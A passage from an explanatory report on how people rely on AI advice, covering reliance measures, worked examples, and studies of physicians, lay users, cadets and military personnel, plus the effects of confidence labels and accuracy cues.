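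A concurrent design doesn't show what the user would have done without the advice. A control group helps. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, one of which had no AI. Comparing the groups with and without AI shows how the advice changed decisions on average, but not whether it changed any particular person's mind.

### Eight possible outcomes

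A user's first decision, the AI's advice and the user's final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying these combinations in the research they reviewed.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
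| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
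| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view doesn't use the user's first decision, so it also works with concurrent designs. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, covers only the four cases in which only the user or only the AI was right at first. The dominance view, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, is about whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Its labels can be confusing, since "beneficial over-reliance" means dropping a wrong answer for a right one, which most people would call taking good advice.

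The views differ most clearly over the first row. Under the traditional view, someone who was wrong, got wrong advice and stayed wrong is over-reliant, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. But leaving them out can hide harm. For example, a patient who thinks their chest pain is indigestion, and hears the same from a chatbot, may feel sure enough not to call a doctor. Researchers could detect this increase in confidence by comparing ratings from before and after the advice, but not by counting changed answers.

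### The measures

The two simplest measures are the agreement rate and the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as follows:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{decisions that the user switched to match the advice}}{\text{first decisions that differed from the advice}}$$

Neither takes account of whether the advice was right.

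For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

If a lawyer values a claim at £20,000, a tool values it at £60,000 and the lawyer settles on £30,000, the weight of advice is 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it fully. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.)

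Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for whether the user's first answer and the advice were right. Relative AI reliance is how often users end with the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they end with the right answer when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. A perfect user would score 1 on both, while someone who always follows the advice would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

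### A worked example

Suppose a user, A, decides 100 cases with two possible answers each, and never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| A's first answer | Advice | Cases | Cases that end right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 34 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 34/40, or 0.85, and relative self-reliance is 3/10, or 0.30. The advice raised A's number of right answers from 50 to 77, but the AI was right in 80 cases, so A would have done better by always following the AI. A gave up seven of the ten correct judgments that the AI contradicted. A would have had to keep six of those ten to match the AI, because A rejected correct advice in six other cases.

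Suppose a second user, B, gives the same first answers but is harder to persuade. B accepts right advice in only 28 of the 40 cases where it would correct a wrong first answer, and keeps nine of the ten correct judgments.

| | User A | User B | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 91% | 79% | 100% |
| Switch rate | 82% | 58% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1 |
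| Relative self-reliance | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |

A and B have the same accuracy but need different help. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, makes the difference clearer. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to advice that contradicts the user. Let $H$ be the share of such advice that the user follows when it is right, and $F$ the share that the user follows when it is wrong. If $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

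$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well a user can tell right advice from wrong, and $c$ measures a general leaning, which is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it. (In the earlier formulas, $c$ meant the share of errors caught.) User A has a $d'$ of about 0.5 and a $c$ of −0.8, while B has a $d'$ of 1.8 and a $c$ of 0.4. B is much better at spotting bad advice but rejects too much good advice to benefit fully from it, while A accepts most advice.

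The same approach can score how well people check a long answer from a chatbot. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts both the unsupported statements a person corrects and the true statements they wrongly change. A test that scored only the corrections would give full marks to someone who distrusted every sentence, so the paper recommends planting true but surprising statements among the errors.

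A single score that combines the two kinds of success can also mislead. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not have a measurably different effect on how often people followed right advice than on how often they followed wrong advice. The AI was right three times in four, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised the score. Separate rates can also show a trade-off. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that explanations shown with confidence scores increased relative self-reliance but reduced relative AI reliance.

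### When reliance is too high

Researchers disagree on how much reliance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions of excessive reliance, and user A meets only one of them.

- The user accepts advice more often than it is right. This is true of A, who ends up agreeing with the AI in 91% of cases when it is right in 80%.
- The user accepts wrong advice more often than right advice. This is false, since A ends up agreeing with 85% of the wrong advice and 92.5% of the right advice.
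- The user gives up right answers for wrong advice more often than wrong answers for right advice. This is also false, at 70% against 85%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* leads to yet another verdict, that A under-relies. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when the user and the AI disagree, and takes the right level to be that of an ideal decision-maker. When A and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 40 cases out of 50. If nothing else in the cases shows who is right, an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI every time. A does so only 82% of the time.

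This affects what a developer does next. User A makes 23 errors, and in 17 of them the final answer matches wrong advice. A needs help telling right advice from wrong, or else should follow the AI more. On the traditional view, A's main problem is over-reliance, and the obvious remedy is a warning to be more sceptical. That warning would do more harm than good if it made A reject right and wrong advice equally often.

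Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting reliance as appropriate only if the user with advice performs better than both the user alone and the AI alone. Neither A nor B meets it. This is a sensible test of whether a human check improves on the AI's accuracy, but a user can fail it even when the advice has helped them enormously.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

People's answers about whether they trust a system only loosely predict their behaviour, though asking them is much easier than measuring what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to believe the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed its advice. The questionnaire therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation (0.425² ≈ 0.181).

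Trust can also stay the same while reliance changes. Schemmer and colleagues found nearly identical trust with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), but relative AI reliance was 39% with explanations and 30% without. Conversely, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, although the label did not affect their accuracy or reliance.

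People's confidence in their own decisions is no better a substitute. In the three-stage experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. A developer who collected only confidence ratings would have thought the explanations improved decisions.

The most important thing to measure is whether users follow right advice and reject wrong advice. A trust questionnaire would not measure this even if it predicted perfectly how often users follow advice. Two users who each follow 80% of the advice can report the same trust, although one rejects mostly wrong advice and the other rejects mostly right advice.

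### Who takes part

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty used a two-step design and four used a concurrent one, so at least two used both. Ten studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so researchers know less about when people reject good advice than about when they follow bad advice.

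Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people, mostly paid online workers, on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or identifying birds. Only four dealt with medicine or criminal justice, and three of those used online workers. None tested legal advice. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. These experiments may provide some evidence about members of the public who consult a chatbot, though an online worker has much less at stake than a patient. They are weak evidence about doctors or intelligence analysts, who know their field and answer for their mistakes.

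Most of the experiments also had a fixed right answer, and participants could either accept or reject the advice. But a chatbot's advice may be partly right, and a user may follow only part of it. Raees and Papangelis consider measures of reliance on this kind of advice badly underdeveloped.

### How often the test makes the AI wrong

Researchers often make sure the AI gives a lot of wrong advice so they can see how users handle it. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but chose hotel reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) showed participants six wrong predictions in 26 questions, including two practice questions.

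The share of wrong advice in a test can decide whether a user seems to improve on the AI. Suppose a user has the same relative AI reliance (0.85) and relative self-reliance (0.30) as user A, and alone is right half the time, whether or not the AI is right. In a test where half the advice is wrong, the user's final accuracy is about 54%, slightly better than the AI's 50%. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same behaviour gives about 89%, clearly worse than the tool. By Schemmer and colleagues' standard, the user's reliance is appropriate in the test but inappropriate in use.

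Users would probably also behave differently when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people looking for targets missed a larger share of them when targets were rare. If the same is true of AI errors, someone who catches 30% of them when half the advice is wrong may catch a far smaller share when only one answer in fifty is wrong. Lyell and Coiera's finding about constantly accurate automation is consistent with this. An experiment with many errors is therefore likely to overstate users' vigilance.

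Testing at a realistic error rate takes many cases. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and its users would have been right without its advice in half of those cases, only one case in 100 counts towards relative self-reliance. Researchers would need about 1,000 cases to get the ten used to calculate user A's score of 0.30. Ten are too few, because the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.11 to 0.60. Getting 100 cases that count would take about 10,000 in total.

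## How often do people follow wrong advice?

In experiments, people follow wrong advice in about one case in ten to well over half of cases. The rate depends on who they are, how convincing the advice looks and what the researchers count as following it. Members of the public also often fail to get good advice from a chatbot that could give it.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three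 of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted figure estimates what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in the other respects the analysis accounted for. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance differences between them could easily shift the raw gap by two or three points. Adjustment also widened the gap in how often a physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 14.4 points (90.5% against 76.1%) to 18.3.

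These figures average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points in the flawed cases, and physicians offered the flawed advice got roughly 62% of those cases right. The effect on people who read the advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

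The trial cannot show whether the AI course helped, since every participant had taken it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy.)

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information lowers the quality of reasoning whatever its source. A misleading note from a colleague might have done as much damage, in which case the result has little to do with AI. This is a good objection, and the trial can't rule it out because the only wrong advice it tested came from ChatGPT.

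Researchers could test for automation bias in the strict sense by giving two groups the same wrong recommendations, telling one group that the advice came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from a colleague with an equally good record. If the ChatGPT group did worse, that would be evidence of the bias. The experiment would also need a group with no advice, because the comparison group in the actual trial had correct advice, which probably raised its scores. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice.

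The right remedy for a hospital depends on why its doctors follow wrong advice. Training them to be more sceptical of AI might help if they trust machines too much, but if any plausible wrong suggestion misleads them, whatever its source, the hospital would do better to reduce the number of wrong suggestions.

### Errors that a model really made

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians who work in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks. They also saw the passages CORA cited, and could change their own answers. The researchers did not warn them that some of CORA's answers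 were wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad. When CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, the physician accepted the advice 64% of the time. In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

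They also judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and their behaviour differed greatly depending on that judgment.

| Did any citation seem to support CORA's answer? | Physician wrong, CORA right: accepted the advice | Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| No | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support the answer, physicians were only slightly more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

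The numbers in the last column are small, and the citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already found the answer plausible may have read the passage generously. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies the quality of the citations separately from the correctness of the answer. The study also had no group that used ordinary reference sources, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question a second time.

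Other studies report much lower rates of harm, often because they use a different denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from a strong AI model. In 12 of these (0.2%), they adopted a wrong AI answer and lost accuracy. Calculated the same way, the dermatology study's rate is 2.3% (17 of 736 decisions) rather than 35%. The pathologists may have been more careful than the dermatologists, or their AI may have been wrong less often. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how often the AI contradicted a pathologist who was right.

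### The Oxford trial

Doctors in these studies received an answer to a fixed question, but patients have to describe the problem themselves, which turns out to be a large part of the difficulty. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. For most people in the last group, that was a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses for each group.

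Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

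The transcripts show where the knowledge went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the loss came before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

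A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in only about half as many final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at choosing among the suggestions than someone picking at random.

Simple deference does not explain this failure. An answer needed only one relevant condition to count as right, so if participants had copied down everything the model suggested, about 69% of their answers would have counted as right, roughly double their actual score. However, a long list of possible illnesses would not have helped them much in deciding whether to call an ambulance.

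Some of the advice was also wrong. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The trial does not report how often participants followed wrong advice.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and how well they did on a scenario did not predict how well people did. A developer that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would miss most of the problem.

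The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but do not know whether people using them would do better. The participants were also reading about symptoms they did not have. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a scenario can convey, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

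### Lay people judging medical and legal advice

People can ignore a poor answer if they can see that it is poor. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether 300 members of the public could do so. They took questions from an online health service where doctors reply to patients, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the model's answers for accuracy. Participants then read a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers, without knowing which was which.

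In the first of three experiments, participants correctly identified whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer about half the time, no better than chance. They were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In another experiment, participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they were similarly willing to follow them. They also rated the inaccurate answers easier to understand, at an average of 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the doctors' answers.

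The doctors' answers were a weak comparison because they were short forum replies, some with spelling mistakes, and a patient might respond differently to a doctor in person. "Inaccurate" also covered answers that most of the physicians had rated as "maybe" accurate, so some may have been harmless. Participants said what they would do about someone else's question, which is very different from acting on advice about their own health.

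Fewer studies have looked at legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked people in Britain how willing they would be to act on advice about traffic, planning and property law. Participants who did not know who had written the advice were more willing to act on the AI's than on a lawyer's, both in the first experiment (50 such participants) and in a repeat (78). In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance, so the AI's appeal did not depend on people mistaking its advice for a lawyer's.

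However, the study compared sources of advice rather than right and wrong answers. It shows that people may find AI legal advice persuasive, but not how often a tenant would make a mistake by following it.

### Cadets and aircraft

An experiment on threat assessment includes the comparison missing from the medical trial. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, were aged 25 or under, and had attended university.

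Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right.

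Whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst made little difference. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. For the comparable public sample, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which gives Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection some support. In the full public sample of 9,000, however, people did respond significantly differently to AI and human advisers, so AI advice may have slightly more influence.

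In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' study, participants could work out the right answer from the picture. Cadets still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

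Even those figures probably understate persuasion, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. If people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%. With two options, 52% is close to chance, so many members of the public were nearly guessing and had good reason to take advice.

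The paper's result on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. It reports that both groups rejected right AI advice in about 45% of rounds (229 of 516 for the cadets), far more often than they followed wrong advice. But 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, and only about half of that advice would have been right. To reach 229, the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, even though their first answers were usually right and so agreed with those recommendations. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

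The experiment has other limits. Cadets are not yet officers, they took part for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. They may have done better because of their training, or because people who choose West Point differ from other students. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, where someone misses a threat because the AI stayed silent, since no cadet faced that situation.

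### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to a real military decision. According to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study rebuilt the interface of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

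*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky helped conduct. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information.

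This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It does not show that they would catch a wrong target, because the study compared responses to a machine with responses to an officer. Personnel could be more sceptical of the machine than of an officer and still approve too many of the machine's mistakes. It is also unclear why the gap disappeared. More detail might have helped participants judge the recommendation, or it might only have made the machine's recommendation seem as credible as the officer's.

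The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that the ship's system had correctly identified, which shows how much harm rejecting correct output can do. It is unclear whether the crew distrusted the system or were so sure of an attack that they gave its output little thought. The West Point experiment has the same difficulty, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because a person who sticks to an answer may distrust the adviser or simply feel confident.

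A survey leaves out much of what affects decisions in combat. Nobody dies if a participant makes a mistake, no commander is waiting for more targets, and participants know that researchers will look at their choices. In a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports that Israeli operators approved suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues doubt similar reports. But if the reports are even partly right, the same army showed aversion in an experiment and a good deal of deference in the field.

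People under attack could also rely on AI advice less than surveys indicate, since they may fall back on what they already believe, as the *Vincennes* case suggests. The Australian Army Research Centre used realistic simulations instead of surveys and found that participants did not always give weight to data from an AI system. Simulations are a better guide than questionnaires, but they cannot reproduce months of working with a system that is usually right.

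### What happens when people and AI work together

Experiments on wrong advice cover only part of people's use of AI, because most advice may be right. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring systems can be compared.

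People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024 across 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI (g = 0.64 and −0.23, respectively).

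*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes how the 2024 results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone on simple right-or-wrong decisions, following wrong advice cannot be the cause, because always following the AI would have matched its accuracy. They must have overridden more right answers than wrong ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources,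 but did not outperform the AI alone.

So the same doctors may reject enough good advice to be less accurate than the AI, and still accept AI mistakes that they would not have made themselves. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see that its doctors did worse than the AI and might tell them to trust it more, which could lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

The averages hide very large differences between studies. Only 171 of the 1,955 results compared the human-AI combination with AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the results agree with the 2024 analysis, which is reassuring because the two cover almost entirely different studies. Paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, which is another reason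 not to apply results from online experiments directly to professionals.

### What makes people more likely to defer

Experts are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still follow it more often than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product.

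| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They were only slightly more accurate than beginners when the suggestion was correct (first column), so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct advice would miss most of the benefit of experience.

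Experts may also use advice differently. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians tend to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people are more likely to adopt it as their own view. Both groups deferred more when they saw the advice first. Knowing about AI may matter less than knowing the subject. In the West Point experiment, neither people's background in AI nor their attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice, after controlling for whether they were cadets.

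The adviser's record matters too. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The large drop in accuracy may partly reflect that good start. Even a description of the adviser's record affected cadets, who changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in training. Young people in the public sample changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

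Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgment by the cadets, and in ordinary life it would be. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A false claim of extensive testing would presumably have had the same effect, so developers' claims about testing have a good deal of influence over the people most inclined to take them seriously.

The best evidence on stakes is the Israeli finding that aversion was strongest when a strike would cause the most collateral damage, but this may not carry over to medicine. Refusing to approve a strike is usually the cautious choice, so doubts about the machine and worries about civilians are both reasons to refuse. When a chatbot advises a patient with chest pain to rest, the cautious choice is to reject the advice, but fear of hospitals or of the bill is a reason to accept it.

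Time pressure probably makes people defer more, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial predicting that the usual pressures on clinicians will compound errors from automation bias. Yet the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did much worse with flawed advice, while cadets with ten seconds to look at an aircraft seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, because a cadet can check the shape of a wing at a glance but a physician may need to reconsider the whole case. The amount of time available therefore probably matters less than whether it is enough to check the advice.

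## Which ways of reporting reliability change what users do?

Warnings about particular answers can help people reject wrong advice, but people also tend to follow mistaken warnings. Explanations and citations often make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, so they can harm users as well as help them.

A general accuracy figure, such as 90% on a set of test cases, can help a user decide whether to consult a tool. But it is the same for every answer, so the user cannot tell from it which answers to check. To decide that, the user needs to know how likely each answer is to be right. In signal detection terms, a general figure can only shift how willing a user is to accept advice ($c$), while a case-specific figure can also help the user tell right advice from wrong ($d'$).

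### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

Qazi and colleagues tested both kinds of information in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

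Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the 14-point loss from flawed advice in the first trial. If the score is an average over all six cases, and the cues made no difference when the advice was right, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points.

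According to the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the three ratings to set the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A single low rating can turn the light red. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% produce a red light because they average 75%.

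The physicians always saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The figure may have made physicians more careful with every case, or the light may have directed them to the flawed answers. Separating the two effects would require four groups of physicians, with one shown neither cue, one only the figure, one only the light, and one both. The distinction matters to developers because displaying a general figure takes almost no computation, while the light needs three more models to assess every answer.

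The light also depends on the three models making different mistakes. Suppose each model misses one wrong recommendation in five. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.8% of wrong recommendations (0.2³). But if half of each model's failures come from the same false information, such as an outdated rule about doses, all three miss about 10%, or about 13 times as many. The light could well be orange or green for all of these.

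Shared errors are probably more common in practice than they were in the trial. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, and a capable model had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well judge the answer correct, because it is the same model. A trial that used ChatGPT's real errors would be a harder and more useful test of the light.

### How people respond to confidence labels

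In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right. For eight puzzles the label was helpful (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), for seven it was misleading, and for five it was medium.

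Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. The labels affected both over-reliance and under-reliance. The published ratios imply that participants gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion about one time in eight when the label was low and about one time in three when it was high. Participants whose first answer was wrong rejected a right suggestion more than four times in five when the label was low and a little over a third of the time when it was high.

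Participants saw a mix of helpful and misleading labels. Excluding the medium labels, the labels were helpful in only 8 of 15 cases, but people followed them anyway. They also rated the advice almost equally useful whether its label was helpful (2.21 out of 4) or misleading (2.09). They rated confident advice much higher than unconfident advice (2.48 against 1.87), so a developer who relied on user ratings would have an incentive to make its system sound more certain than it should.

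### Warning users about miscalibration

Most people do not notice when a system is overconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident version recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident version recognised that it was underconfident. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was well calibrated, but by only 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

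In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so their final results did not significantly improve.

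Someone who knows that a system's confidence is 10 points too high on average could subtract 10 points and still use the figures to decide which answers to check. Participants instead seem to have become more sceptical of the whole system, as their trust in its predictions fell even though those were as accurate as before. Developers would therefore do better to correct the figures before showing them, as they could with Tool C in the earlier example, than to display uncorrected figures with a warning.

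### Learning what a signal means

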